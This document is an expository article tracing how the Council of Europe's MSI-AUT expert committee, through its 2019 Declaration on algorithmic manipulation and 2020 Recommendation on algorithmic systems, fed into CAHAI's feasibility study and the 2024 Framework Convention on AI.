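# From MSI-AUT to the Council of Europe's AI Treaty: How an Expert Committee's Work Fed into CAHAI and the Framework Convention

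## What was MSI-AUT, and what did it produce?

MSI-AUT was a Council of Europe committee of 13 experts that worked in 2018 and 2019 on how algorithms, automated data processing and artificial intelligence affect human rights. Its members drafted a recommendation to governments on algorithmic systems and a declaration on manipulation by algorithms, and they supervised two studies. As their mandate was ending, the Council of Europe began the work that led to its AI treaty, the 2024 Framework Convention, and the people who prepared it could draw on MSI-AUT's texts.

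### The Council of Europe and its instruments

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. It has 46 member states (47 in MSI-AUT's time, before Russia's exclusion in 2022) and is separate from the European Union, although every EU country belongs to it. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies. The member governments make decisions in the Committee of Ministers. Steering committees of government representatives work under it, each with its own field. MSI-AUT was a temporary group of specialists under the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI), which covered the media and the internet.

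The legal force of a Council of Europe text depends on its type, and everything MSI-AUT wrote was non-binding. A convention is a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it, meaning those that formally accept its obligations after signing. A recommendation sets out what the Committee of Ministers thinks all member governments should do. States do not ratify it, and a government that ignores it breaks no treaty, though the ministers can ask governments to report on what they have done. A declaration is a public statement of the ministers' position and does not bind states either.

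### A small committee with a wide brief

The Council of Europe's terms of reference, *Committee of Experts on Human Rights Dimensions of Automated Data Processing*, gave MSI-AUT three tasks for its term from 1 January 2018 to 31 December 2019. The committee was to follow up an earlier study on algorithms with a view to a "possible standard setting instrument". It was also to study new digital technologies, including AI, to guide future standard-setting, and to study defamation law. The defamation study fits with the other two tasks only because the parent committee dealt with the media.

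The CDMSI designated seven members to represent states, and the Council of Europe's Secretary General appointed six independent experts. The committee held four two-day meetings in Strasbourg. Its plenary budget of €34,100 a year had to cover travel, interpretation, translation and printing. The secretariat contributed half of one senior post and half of one support post.

The membership list, the Council of Europe's *Committee Members* (2018), gives a country for seven of the 13 names, which matches the number of state seats:

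- Luukas Ilves (Estonia), of the Lisbon Council think tank, who chaired the committee
- Jorge Cancio (Switzerland)
- Natali Helberger (the Netherlands)
- Tanja Kerševan Smokvina (Slovenia)
- Joe McNamee (Ireland)
- Evgenios Nastos (Greece)
- Pierluigi Perri (Italy)

The other six were the vice-chair Wolfgang Schulz, a law professor in Hamburg; the computer scientist Abraham Bernstein; the philosopher Luciano Floridi; the computer security researcher Seda Gürses; Gabrielle Guillemin, a lawyer at the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19; and Karen Yeung, who worked on law and ethics at Birmingham.

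Of the members in state seats on the 2018 list, only Cancio and Nastos held government posts. Helberger and Perri were professors, and McNamee had until recently run European Digital Rights, a network of campaigners. MSI-AUT's drafts are therefore better evidence of what specialists wanted than of what governments would accept. Governments considered the drafts afterwards, in the CDMSI and the Committee of Ministers. Companies, campaigners and EU officials could attend MSI-AUT's meetings but not vote, and staff from Google, Microsoft and Amnesty International attended.

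The earlier study, the Council of Europe's *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018), document DGI(2017)12, came from another temporary group under the CDMSI, the Committee of Experts on Internet Intermediaries (MSI-NET), which Schulz had chaired in 2016 and 2017. Benjamin Wagner was the study's rapporteur. *Algorithms and Human Rights* examines the rights at stake one by one, from fair trial to free elections. It mainly argues that code affects people's rights only once people build a decision process around it, so that process needs scrutiny. An official without the time, context or skill to disagree may rubber-stamp the machine's proposal, and a rule that covers only fully automated decisions would then miss much of the problem.

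The group doubted that publishing source code would help much. Firms guard it, Google changes its algorithm hundreds of times a year, and the code of a learning system may not explain its results. The group preferred disclosure of selected facts, such as the variables a system uses and the goal it optimises. It conceded that there was "far too little information" for well-founded decisions, but still reached nine conclusions. These included that public administrations should assess the human rights impact of algorithmic decision-making before using it, that there should be certification and auditing, and, in the last conclusion, that the Council of Europe should work towards its own standard-setting instruments. MSI-AUT's terms of reference name the group's study as the basis for MSI-AUT's first task.

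### Manipulation, and who answers for harm

MSI-AUT's first text was a declaration, which neither its terms of reference nor the Council of Europe's (2018) notice for the opening meeting in March 2018 lists among the planned outputs. By September of that year, the members had a draft on "manipulative capabilities". According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2018), they cut it to four messages: harms from data that go beyond privacy, effects on people who gain nothing from the technology, manipulation itself, and the fairness of elections. The Committee of Ministers adopted the declaration on 13 February 2019. The head of the Information Society Department told the members the next month that it had been adopted "without change", according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2019) of their third session.

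The Council of Europe's *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities* (2019) argues that computers can infer intimate facts about people from easily available data, and that those who run the systems can then sort people into groups and target them individually. Machine learning tools can also change people's choices as well as predict them, sometimes without people noticing. The ministers saw this as a threat to "cognitive autonomy", the capacity to form opinions and take decisions independently, and hence to democracy, which depends on citizens having that capacity. Data protection law covers only part of the danger, because a system that optimises for some goal at scale also changes the surroundings of people who never used it.

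The ministers asked governments to consider protections beyond privacy law, to open a public debate on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and to put legal guarantees in place against manipulation. They suggested that influence is unacceptable when it works subliminally, exploits a person's vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or encroaches on the independence of their decision. They offered almost no evidence of how large such effects are and called them "underexplored". The Declaration is best read as a warning and a request for research.

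At their first meeting, the members decided that Yeung's study, document DGI(2019)05, would focus on the concept of responsibility. Yeung (2019), in *Responsibility and AI*, distinguishes responsibility for what has already happened from the duties people have in advance, and argues that a society needs both. She also distinguishes tangible harm to health, property or the environment from violations of human rights. For tangible harm, the legal models include liability for intentional wrongs, liability for negligence, strict liability without fault, and compulsory insurance. Each strikes a different balance between the freedom of those who act and the security of those who might suffer, and Yeung holds that choosing among them is a matter of social policy. For human rights violations, responsibility is already strict, so nobody needs to prove fault once a violation has been established.

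This lets her answer the familiar argument that a "responsibility gap" opens when an AI system acts in ways its makers did not foresee, because they cannot fairly be blamed for those actions. Yeung argues that this depends on one narrow moral theory, based only on the agent's conduct, with no regard for the victim. Legal systems give weight to the victim's interests, so they have long had ways of dividing liability among several contributors to one injury. She proposes a principle of reciprocity, under which those who deploy these systems and profit from them must answer for the consequences.

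Yeung is sceptical of two easier answers, voluntary ethics codes and human supervision. The codes have no enforcement behind them, and a human supervisor may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system they only partly control. Yeung's example is a May 2016 crash in which a Tesla in semi-automated mode hit a truck that its autopilot had failed to detect. Investigators found no defect in the autopilot, and responsibility stayed with the driver.

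Yeung gives several reasons why existing human rights law would not be enough. People can hardly assert a right against a system whose workings they cannot see. Some data protection rights apply only to fully automated decisions. People sign rights away in exchange for free services. Courts are better at remedying a large injury to a few people than a slight one to millions. Together, the slight injuries may erode the social conditions people need to think, choose and hold each other to account at all, and no individual claim captures that harm. Yeung doubts that new individual rights would solve this last problem. She argues that states already have a duty under the European Convention to protect people from private companies as well as from officials, and that to fulfil it they need ways to prevent violations, collective complaints procedures, and independent authorities that can investigate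 and punish.

Yeung's study is stronger on the problems than on the remedies. Strict responsibility helps a claimant only after a violation has been established, and her own account of opacity explains why that is the hard part. For collective harms, she calls for new institutions and a new "vocabulary" of rights without designing either. MSI-AUT kept some distance from the study. At the March 2019 session, members wanted it made clear that the aim was to reinvigorate human rights protection, not to overhaul it, and they accepted that an independent study could go further than their draft recommendation. The remaining study, which the consultant Emeric Prevost drafted, covers liability and jurisdiction in civil and administrative defamation law.

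### The 2020 Recommendation

Julia Powles, an outside consultant, wrote the first version of the committee's main product because the appointed rapporteur had become unavailable. McNamee and Perri then took over the draft. A public consultation in 2019 brought in more than 50 sets of comments, some of them conflicting. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2019) records that the members went through the text line by line at their last meeting and agreed on it by consensus on 24 September 2019. They could still send written objections for a few days, but none did. At the same meeting, they heard that the Council of Europe was setting up CAHAI, the committee that would examine whether an AI treaty was feasible.

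The experts' final text dates from 4 November 2019, according to Access Now's *Experts are finished, politicians to deliver* (2019). The CDMSI sent it to national delegations the next day, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 8 April 2020. Europe was then in its first COVID-19 lockdowns, and Agence Europe's *Committee of Ministers publishes guidelines to prevent human rights violations* presented the text as a call to take precautions when using algorithms against the pandemic.

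The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020) opens with a preamble and nine requests to governments, the first of which is to bring their laws and practices into line with the guidelines in an appendix. The appendix contains nearly all of the substance. Part A sets out scope and context. Part B covers the obligations of states, which follow from the European Convention on Human Rights. Part C covers the responsibilities of companies and relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a firm must respect human rights whether or not its government requires it to. Parts B and C have the same six headings: general principles, data management, analysis and modelling, transparency and remedies, precautionary measures, and research. The safeguards under them include impact assessment, testing, transparency,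 a right to contest decisions, effective remedies and independent oversight.

The drafters wrote about "algorithmic systems", a wider category than AI. They defined them as applications that collect, clean, sort or classify data or draw inferences from it, or that select, prioritise, recommend or decide, often with the help of mathematical optimisation. A system does not have to learn to meet this definition. This was deliberate, since in March 2019 the members had asked for a preamble making clear that the text covered other automated processes besides machine learning. A government therefore cannot escape the guidelines by showing that its benefits software follows fixed rules. The drawback is that the category is broad enough to include e-mail spam filters, which the drafters give as an example.

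The second definition, of "high risk", narrows the scope. It applies to the use of algorithmic systems in processes or decisions that can have serious consequences for individuals, and to situations where a lack of alternatives makes an infringement of rights particularly likely. Examples are a public service that people cannot opt out of and risk assessment of individuals in the courts. The label depends on the use and its setting, so the same software may be high risk in a courtroom and harmless elsewhere. In the guidelines, the Council of Europe wants impact assessments to be mandatory specifically for high-risk systems and sent to independent experts for review.

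### Reception

That threshold drew criticism from inside the Council of Europe. In the *Opinion on the Draft Recommendation on the Human Rights Impact* (2019), the committee of the parties to Convention 108, the organisation's data protection treaty, welcomed the central place the experts' draft gave to impact assessments and its provisions on identifying and contesting algorithmic decisions. But the committee pointed out that the modernised Convention 108 requires those who process personal data to examine the likely impact beforehand whatever the level of risk, so an obligation limited to high-risk systems is narrower than one states had already negotiated. It noted that the draft gave no method for carrying out the assessments. It also objected to the draft's reasoning about opt-outs, because a person who cannot refuse a system is harder to protect but not necessarily more affected by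 it.

The high-risk threshold and the opt-out reasoning remained in the adopted text, but other remarks from the same committee match changes in the wording. Under the draft, companies were to inform people of their choice over consent where a system had "potential for significant human rights impacts". The committee warned that readers would infer that no such duty existed for other systems, and the adopted version omits the qualifier. The committee also criticised the passage on data security for covering only outsiders, and the adopted version also mentions a company's own staff.

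Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had submitted comments jointly with the Wikimedia Foundation, welcomed the experts' paper "with great enthusiasm" and urged governments not to weaken it, since the CDMSI could still propose changes. Among other things, it had asked for an explicit mention of freedom of assembly, which the text contains, and for mandatory impact assessments of systems that public authorities deploy, which the text includes only for high-risk systems. It had also wanted the text to separate impact assessment, as a duty of states, from "due diligence", as the process for companies, but Part C uses both terms for companies.

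The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2020), which had attended the committee's meetings as an observer, was pleased to find most of its suggestions in the adopted text but complained that the duty to consult civil society was too weak. It had wanted the guidelines to say explicitly that states must consult civil society and human rights organisations when they draft laws on algorithmic systems and when they carry out impact assessments. The wording supports this criticism. The general request for dialogue at the front of the Recommendation names civil society, but the guideline on legislation refers only to "all relevant stakeholders and affected parties", and the one on impact assessments asks states to conduct them "consultatively". The experts' draft of the general request had also called for "regular, inclusive, meaningful and transparent consultation", but the word "meaningful"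 was removed as the text went through the government committees, before the ministers adopted it.

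## How did MSI-AUT's work reach CAHAI and its feasibility study?

CAHAI and MSI-AUT overlapped for nearly four months. In Helsinki on 17 May 2019, the foreign ministers of the member states told their deputies to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, and on 11 September the deputies set up CAHAI to do so. MSI-AUT agreed on its draft recommendation 13 days later. When CAHAI first met, from 18 to 20 November, governments still had a few days left to comment on that draft. CAHAI had planned its second meeting for March 2020, a month before the ministers adopted the Recommendation, but the Council of Europe's *Plenary Meetings* shows that it met in July instead. It therefore had the adopted text available when it wrote most of its feasibility study.

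### A committee of governments

Until then, the organisation's work on AI had consisted of studies, guidelines and recommendations, according to a Council of Europe (2019) note for its human rights steering committee. CAHAI had to find out whether governments could go further and agree on law. Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs*, which summarises a session that included MSI-AUT's Joe McNamee, presents CAHAI as the first international effort to move beyond ethical frameworks for AI. Neither the note nor CAHAI's terms of reference credits MSI-AUT with the idea. The note lists the Declaration on manipulation among several recent texts, including an ethical charter for AI in the courts and advice from the organisation's Commissioner for Human Rights, but does not mention the draft recommendation.

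The Council of Europe's terms of reference, *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), gave the committee until the end of 2021 to examine "the feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework for AI, based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAHAI had to consult widely and take account of work by "other Council of Europe bodies". That phrase covered MSI-AUT without naming it, as well as every other Council of Europe committee that had written about AI.

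Each of the 47 governments had one vote in CAHAI and could send representatives "of the highest possible rank" with expertise in digital governance. The plenary budget was €80,000 a year, more than twice MSI-AUT's. Canada, Japan, Mexico, the United States and the Holy See could attend without a vote, as could the EU, other international organisations, internet companies and civil society groups. Because governments held the votes, a text CAHAI agreed on was good evidence of what states would accept.

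CAHAI divided its work among three groups. The Policy Development Group drafted the feasibility study, a legal frameworks group was to work on the future instrument, and a third group planned the consultations. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Progress Report* (2020), the consultations group had 13 government representatives and 10 participants and observers, and CAHAI identified more than 220 organisations and people to consult. The consultation was not due until 2021, after the study was finished, so the study's chapter on the consultation's "main conclusions" contains only plans.

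After MSI-AUT, expert work under the CDMSI continued in MSI-DIG, not in CAHAI. While CAHAI considered a treaty, MSI-DIG was drafting another non-binding recommendation, this one on freedom of expression and digital technologies.

Some people attended both committees, however, and those on record were outside participants. The data protection committee sent an expert to every MSI-AUT meeting, and a footnote in the Council of Europe's opinion on the draft recommendation names him as Alessandro Mantelero, a professor in Turin. He then wrote one of the expert reports for CAHAI. Francesca Fanucci of ECNL attended MSI-AUT's last meeting and later coordinated CAHAI's mapping of the people and groups to consult. ECNL's *Responsible AI* explains that ECNL sat in CAHAI on behalf of the Council of Europe's conference of international NGOs. At MSI-AUT's last meeting, Jan Kleijssen, the director responsible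 for the information society, also told members that their recommendation would feed into the Council of Europe's wider work on AI. The Council of Europe's report of the meeting records that the experts offered to keep cooperating, "including in the context of the CAHAI". Attendance at both committees proves little about influence, and the text of the study is better evidence of it.

### The argument for binding rules

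The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (17 December 2020) starts from the position that existing law applies to AI. The European Convention on Human Rights applies online and offline, whatever the technology, and CAHAI accepted that there was "no legal vacuum". But states had agreed on most of the relevant rules before AI systems were widely used, and CAHAI found several gaps.

One comes from broad wording. The right to a fair trial does not spell out that a defendant may inspect and challenge evidence produced by an AI system, so judges in different countries may read it differently. Discrimination law has a similar weakness, because it usually protects listed characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. An online shop might find that users of a certain browser will pay more, and charge them more. That may be unfair, but browser choice is not a protected characteristic.

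CAHAI also found that the law did not explicitly guarantee some principles on which other rights depend, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and explainability. Someone who cannot find out how a system reached a decision can hardly show that it discriminated. Convention 108+, the modernised version of Convention 108, helps only where a system processes personal data. Its protection against automated decisions covers only those that are "solely" automated. CAHAI warned that a very limited check by an official, perhaps one short of time or information, could make that right worthless.

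The remaining gap concerns harm to society as a whole. People can go to court when an AI system violates their rights, but legal recourse for damage to elections, democratic institutions or the legal system is underdeveloped. CAHAI concluded that these risks called for public oversight and clear duties for those who build and use the systems. It also argued that uncertainty about the rules could hold back useful innovation and cross-border trade.

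Ethics guidelines could not fill these gaps. Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had reviewed 116 documents on ethical AI for the committee and found that they agreed on general principles but differed sharply on how to put them into practice. Transparency was the most common principle, yet it was unclear whether it meant publishing source code, opening training data to auditors or something else. Only just over half of the documents mentioned human rights. Above all, guidelines depend on the goodwill of those meant to follow them, whose interests may differ from those of the people affected. National law offered little more. In CAHAI's survey, 30 member states had AI strategies or policies, but only four had specific legislation, on matters such as self-driving cars.

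CAHAI therefore recommended a binding instrument with general principles, combined with binding or non-binding texts for particular sectors. Regulation should depend on the risk of each use. Harmless uses would need no extra regulation, while states should consider bans or moratoriums for uses such as social scoring, covert manipulation and mass surveillance by remote biometric recognition.

The argument that the law has gaps is stronger than the argument that a treaty would close them. The browser example, for instance, calls for a change in discrimination law, which a treaty of general principles might not bring about. Another limit, which CAHAI acknowledged, is that no state has to ratify a treaty, even one it voted for.

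### Nine principles and a choice of instruments

CAHAI set out nine principles for the future instrument, each with rights for individuals and obligations for states. The principles started from rights already codified in international law, according to *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on the study for general readers. Some proposals restate those rights, and others would go beyond them, such as a right to refuse contact with an AI system in certain cases.

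| Principle | Example of what CAHAI proposed |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | People may refuse to interact with an AI system when this could harm their dignity |
| Prevention of harm | Developers and users test systems before and during use |
| Human freedom and autonomy | People can contest a decision based on AI and have a person review it |
| Non-discrimination, gender equality, fairness and diversity | Independent auditors check public systems for discriminatory effects before deployment |
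| Transparency and explainability | People receive a meaningful explanation when a system has legal effects on them |
| Data protection and privacy | States protect people from AI-driven mass surveillance, if essential through a ban |
| Accountability and responsibility | States establish public oversight and could consider class actions |
| Democracy | States counter the use of AI for unlawful interference in elections |
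| Rule of law | People who claim harm from an AI system get the information they need for an effective remedy |

CAHAI then compared legal forms. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would be the strongest commitment, but it is poorly suited to detailed obligations and would send technical cases to an overburdened court. Amending Convention 108+ on data protection or the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime would let states use existing supervision networks. But each treaty covers only part of the problem, and states had just revised Convention 108+ in 2018.

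The other binding option was a new treaty, either a convention or a framework convention. A convention typically creates specific rights and obligations, and CAHAI thought it could protect individuals and companies directly. A framework convention sets out broad principles, which people cannot rely on in court until their state has passed further legislation. States keep considerable freedom in how they apply it and can add detailed protocols later. CAHAI feared that too rigid a convention would put governments off or hinder research. It left the choice open and asked the ministers to let it work on elements that "could include a binding legal instrument".

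Non-binding texts are quick to adopt and easy to revise, and CAHAI wanted them as a supplement. But it did not think voluntary measures could protect rights adequately on their own, because they lack enforcement. By the same reasoning, MSI-AUT's Recommendation was not enough on its own, however good its guidelines were.

### Where CAHAI cited MSI-AUT

Nine of the feasibility study's 179 paragraphs refer to MSI-AUT's texts. Most of these references are to the 2020 Recommendation, and none are to the study on defamation.

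CAHAI's most consequential use of the Recommendation is in a footnote on the second page of the feasibility study, where it explains that by "AI systems" it means algorithmic systems of any kind, including rule-based ones, and quotes the Recommendation's definition in full. The Council of Europe's *Draft Feasibility Study* (2020), which the Policy Development Group produced in October, contained the same definition. It also contained a separate test that counted a system as AI if it had one or more listed features, such as the capacity to pursue a goal by acquiring and applying data, or to influence its environment. By December CAHAI had dropped the list and kept the Recommendation's definition, so MSI-AUT's wording determined how much software the study covered.

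It was a working definition, however, and CAHAI expected to refine it later. A few members wanted a clearer one for the legal framework. CAHAI also observed in paragraph 7, where it surveyed earlier texts, that the Council of Europe had no uniform definition of AI. MSI-AUT's texts illustrate this, since the Recommendation defines its central term, while the Declaration uses "technologies", "data-based systems" and "machine learning tools" without defining any of them.

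In paragraph 136, which matters most for the later treaty, CAHAI wrote that a convention could regulate AI more comprehensively, "building further on this Feasibility Study and on Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1". This is the only passage that presents MSI-AUT's work as a foundation for a treaty. CAHAI did not specify which of the Recommendation's guidelines it had in mind, and the remark concerns a full convention, which would contain more specific rights and duties than a framework convention.

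In paragraph 82, CAHAI supported its argument about gaps by citing Karen Yeung's study for the limits of existing human rights provisions, after Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius's study of discrimination and Catelijne Muller's report on the impact of AI. CAHAI adopted Yeung's diagnosis but not her remedies. It did not cite her on liability, the subject on which she had most to offer. It reported that views differed on whether AI needed special liability rules, and thought that the existing burden of proof could in general produce reasonable solutions. It also left out her principle of reciprocity.

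Two further references concern duties. In paragraph 91, the Council of Europe cites the Recommendation and an earlier one on human rights and business as sources for companies' responsibility to respect human rights. CAHAI later went further, drawing on Muller to suggest that a legal structure obliging companies to comply might be appropriate where their interests diverge from the public's. In paragraph 169, the Council of Europe recalls that the Recommendation had called on public and private organisations to carry out human rights impact assessments, but does not mention that these were to be mandatory only for high-risk systems. CAHAI proposed a uniform model for such assessments, which would also cover democracy and the rule of law. Such a model would answer the data protection committee's complaint that MSI-AUT's draft gave no method.

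The other references carry less weight. Paragraph 12 describes AI systems as "socio-technical", meaning that their effects depend on their purpose, their data and the organisation and society around them as well as on their design. Its only citation is a "see also" to the Recommendation. Paragraph 11 lists the Recommendation among many documents on the effects of AI. Paragraph 49 lists the Declaration, the Recommendation and Yeung's study as part of the Council of Europe's past work, and correctly attributes the earlier study on algorithms to MSI-NET. CAHAI quoted the Declaration's request that states assess "the need for stricter regulatory or other measures", the passage that best suited its own mandate.

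Other parts of the study resemble MSI-AUT's work but do not cite it. CAHAI's warning against covert manipulation recalls the Declaration. In a footnote on human oversight, CAHAI warns of a "moral or legal 'crumple zone'", a phrase Yeung had used but did not coin. CAHAI also cites academic publications by Yeung, MSI-AUT member Luciano Floridi and Julia Powles, the consultant who wrote the first version of the Recommendation. These publications are their own scholarship and would have been available to CAHAI even if MSI-AUT had never met.

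### The other sources

CAHAI commissioned its main evidence itself. According to the Council of Europe's *First meeting of the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*, the opening session was to cover AI's impact on people and society, existing soft law, and binding international law. The three expert reports divide the subject the same way. Muller wrote on the impact, Ienca and Vayena on ethics guidelines, and Mantelero on binding instruments in data protection, health, democracy and justice.

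These reports shaped the study's central argument more clearly than MSI-AUT's texts did. CAHAI expressly supported Mantelero's conclusion that existing instruments do not always provide adequate safeguards, and the whole case for new law depends on that conclusion. It cited both Muller and Mantelero on the missing guarantees of oversight and transparency. According to a footnote, the nine principles came from Ienca and Vayena's report and CAHAI's own discussions. CAHAI's account is better evidence of their origin than *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022), a later proposal for assessing AI systems, which lists the Recommendation among the relevant sources for the principles, along with Muller's report and several other texts.

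The data protection committee sent Mantelero to MSI-AUT's meetings to keep the draft recommendation consistent with its own standards. Ideas could just as well have passed from data protection into MSI-AUT as the other way, so his presence there does not make his report a product of MSI-AUT.

The Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments, contributed political support. On 22 October 2020, it adopted seven reports on AI and recommended that the ministers back a "legally binding instrument", possibly a convention, covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Unlike MSI-AUT, the Assembly asked outright for a treaty. CAHAI cited the Assembly's call in the same paragraph that named the Recommendation as something to build on. The process was already under way when the Assembly acted. The ministers had raised the possibility of a legal framework in May 2019,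 and the Policy Development Group's draft of 13 October 2020 stated that "a legal and binding response can now be built where needed". The group may have expected the Assembly's call, since the Assembly's political committee had issued its report in September.

MSI-AUT's influence is hardest to separate from that of Convention 108+. The convention already contained duties of transparency, accountability and impact assessment, and protection against purely automated decisions. CAHAI acknowledged that many of its own high-level principles were "to some extent" in the convention. Even on human rights impact assessments, where CAHAI named the Recommendation, it also cited the data protection committee's guidelines. MSI-AUT's contribution is more distinctive where it goes beyond data protection law, in its wide definition of algorithmic systems and its concern with rights other than privacy. In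 the preamble to their draft, which the Council of Europe attached to the data protection committee's opinion, the experts had argued that the effects of algorithmic systems on human rights "are broader and call for additional protections". CAHAI reached the same conclusion a year later, writing that a new instrument should extend to non-personal data, other human rights and harm to society, but it did not cite MSI-AUT on this point.

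## How did CAHAI's work become a treaty, and where does the treaty stand?

CAHAI spent its last year turning the feasibility study into a proposal for a treaty. It first consulted organisations through a questionnaire open from 30 March to 9 May 2021. The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) counts 260 responses: 31% from civil society, 28% from governments and public administrations, 20% from academics, 19% from business and the rest from internet technicians. All but 26 came from Europe, according to ECNL's *AI policy, message delivered* (2021).

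Most respondents wanted legal regulation. 85% disagreed that self-regulation by companies was sufficient to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and 74% disagreed that existing legal instruments were sufficient. They saw the greatest risks in the courts and law enforcement, followed closely by national security. Almost four in five wanted a binding instrument to include impact assessments. They disagreed so strongly about facial recognition in public places that the analysts saw no consensus.

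The secretariat, which wrote the analysis with an outside expert, took the 74% as support for a binding treaty. That goes further than the answers support, because respondents were asked only whether existing instruments, binding or not, were enough. They had also chosen to take part, so the percentages are a poor guide to general opinion. The responses did give CAHAI evidence that organisations in every sector it had approached were open to regulation.

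### CAHAI's final paper

CAHAI adopted its conclusions at its last plenary meeting, from 30 November to 2 December 2021. In the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), CAHAI again recommended a binding instrument, which it now called "transversal", meaning it would cover AI in all sectors.

The feasibility study had left open whether the treaty should give rights to individuals or only impose duties on states. CAHAI now leaned towards doing both. People would have the right to obtain an effective remedy, to know when they were dealing with an AI system or when one was used in a decision about them, and to choose to deal with a human instead. Public authorities would have to offer human review of such decisions unless there were overriding grounds not to. CAHAI also wanted protection for whistle-blowers and independent national supervisory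 authorities.

States would classify AI systems by risk, for example as low, high or unacceptable, and the treaty would allow them to ban or suspend the unacceptable ones. As in the feasibility study, CAHAI singled out biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. But it said a state should consider a ban only if no other feasible measure would work equally well, and should be able to lift the ban if the risk fell.

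CAHAI was firm that the rules should apply to public and private actors alike. It left out national defence because the Council of Europe's Statute puts defence outside the organisation's remit. On national security and "dual use" systems, which have both civilian and military applications, it could only recommend further consideration.

Several civil society organisations that took part in CAHAI's work thought the result fell "far short" of what was needed, according to *The Council of Europe's recommendation for a legal framework on AI*. ECNL objected to the exclusion of military and national security uses, and Francesca Fanucci called it "particularly worrisome" that states could decide whether to include dual-use AI. Strictly speaking, CAHAI had excluded only defence, but ECNL was right to see a danger in what CAHAI left open.

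CAHAI also wanted states outside Europe to be able to join, as many had joined the Council of Europe's treaties on cybercrime and data protection. It hoped this would widen the treaty's reach and create more even conditions for companies and researchers working across borders. The drawback was that the negotiators would include governments not bound by the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Two years of negotiation

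The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over on 1 January 2022, six weeks before the ministers were due to discuss CAHAI's paper. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), required it to set up an international negotiation and deliver a legal instrument by 15 November 2023. The instrument was to be based on the organisation's standards and be "conducive to innovation". Each member state had one vote, while the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and other participants could not vote.

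On 30 June 2022, the ministers asked the CAI for a legally binding instrument, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They later specified a framework convention, the looser of the two kinds of treaty that CAHAI had compared.

In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) names 11 non-member states that took part in the drafting. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Another 68 participants represented civil society and industry.

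The European Commission negotiated for the EU, which was drafting its own AI Act at the same time. In August 2022, the Commission had asked for permission to open negotiations, and the EU's governments granted it in November. According to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, supported the negotiations but wanted strong safeguards for the people AI affects.

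Little is known about what each government argued for. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the CAI worked in ten plenary sessions and in confidential drafting sessions, and that the published plenary documents contain no information about national positions. This secrecy is normal for Council of Europe treaties. The best evidence of the bargaining is therefore the drafts that the CAI chose to publish.

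The "Zero Draft" of June 2022 stayed close to CAHAI's paper. The CAI took comments on it at a meeting that September, described in ICC Sweden's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022). A revised version in February 2023 changed little, but in the Consolidated Working Draft of July 2023 the negotiators removed much of what CAHAI had proposed on companies and individual rights.

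In December 2023, a month after the original deadline, the negotiators were still divided over the preamble. The Council of Europe's draft from that month contains three alternative passages on the misuse of AI. The most strongly worded condemns its use "by some States for repressive purposes, often by leveraging private sector tools". The final preamble opposes repressive uses but mentions neither "some States" nor the private sector.

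The ministers had by then extended the deadline to 30 April 2024, as later Council of Europe terms of reference show. The CAI finished in March. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

### How far the treaty reaches companies

The Zero Draft applied to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", as CAHAI had wanted. It used CAHAI's terms "AI provider", "AI user" and "AI subject", and gave AI subjects specific rights, including human review and access to relevant records. In July 2023 the negotiators deleted these terms, the rights attached to them and the equal treatment of public and private actors, and Stoyanova notes that they never restored any of it.

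Critics have blamed non-European governments, especially the United States, for weakening the safeguards and shutting out civil society. Stoyanova reports this criticism but warns that the influence of individual states is hard to document. The drafts show when the text changed but not who demanded the change. The charge of exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the 68 participants listed in the explanatory report, unless they attended the plenaries but missed the drafting sessions where governments settled the wording.

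The compromise is in Article 3(1) of the treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) published as number 225 in its treaty series. Under subparagraph (a), each party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. A company that runs a benefits system for a ministry therefore falls under the full treaty.

Subparagraph (b) covers all other private activity, such as a bank's use of AI to decide who gets a loan. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from such activity in line with the treaty's object and purpose. It can do this either by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

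A government therefore cannot ignore the private sector, but the second option contains no minimum list of safeguards. According to the explanatory report, measures under the treaty may include non-binding ones, such as guidance, and even industry agreements that facilitate self-regulation. Most respondents to CAHAI's consultation had considered self-regulation insufficient.

A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) was satisfied that the draft reflected most of the ethical principles the Assembly had endorsed. But it regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors" and wanted member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaigning group with observer status in the CAI, shared the concern. Its *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* warns of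 a potentially significant loophole.

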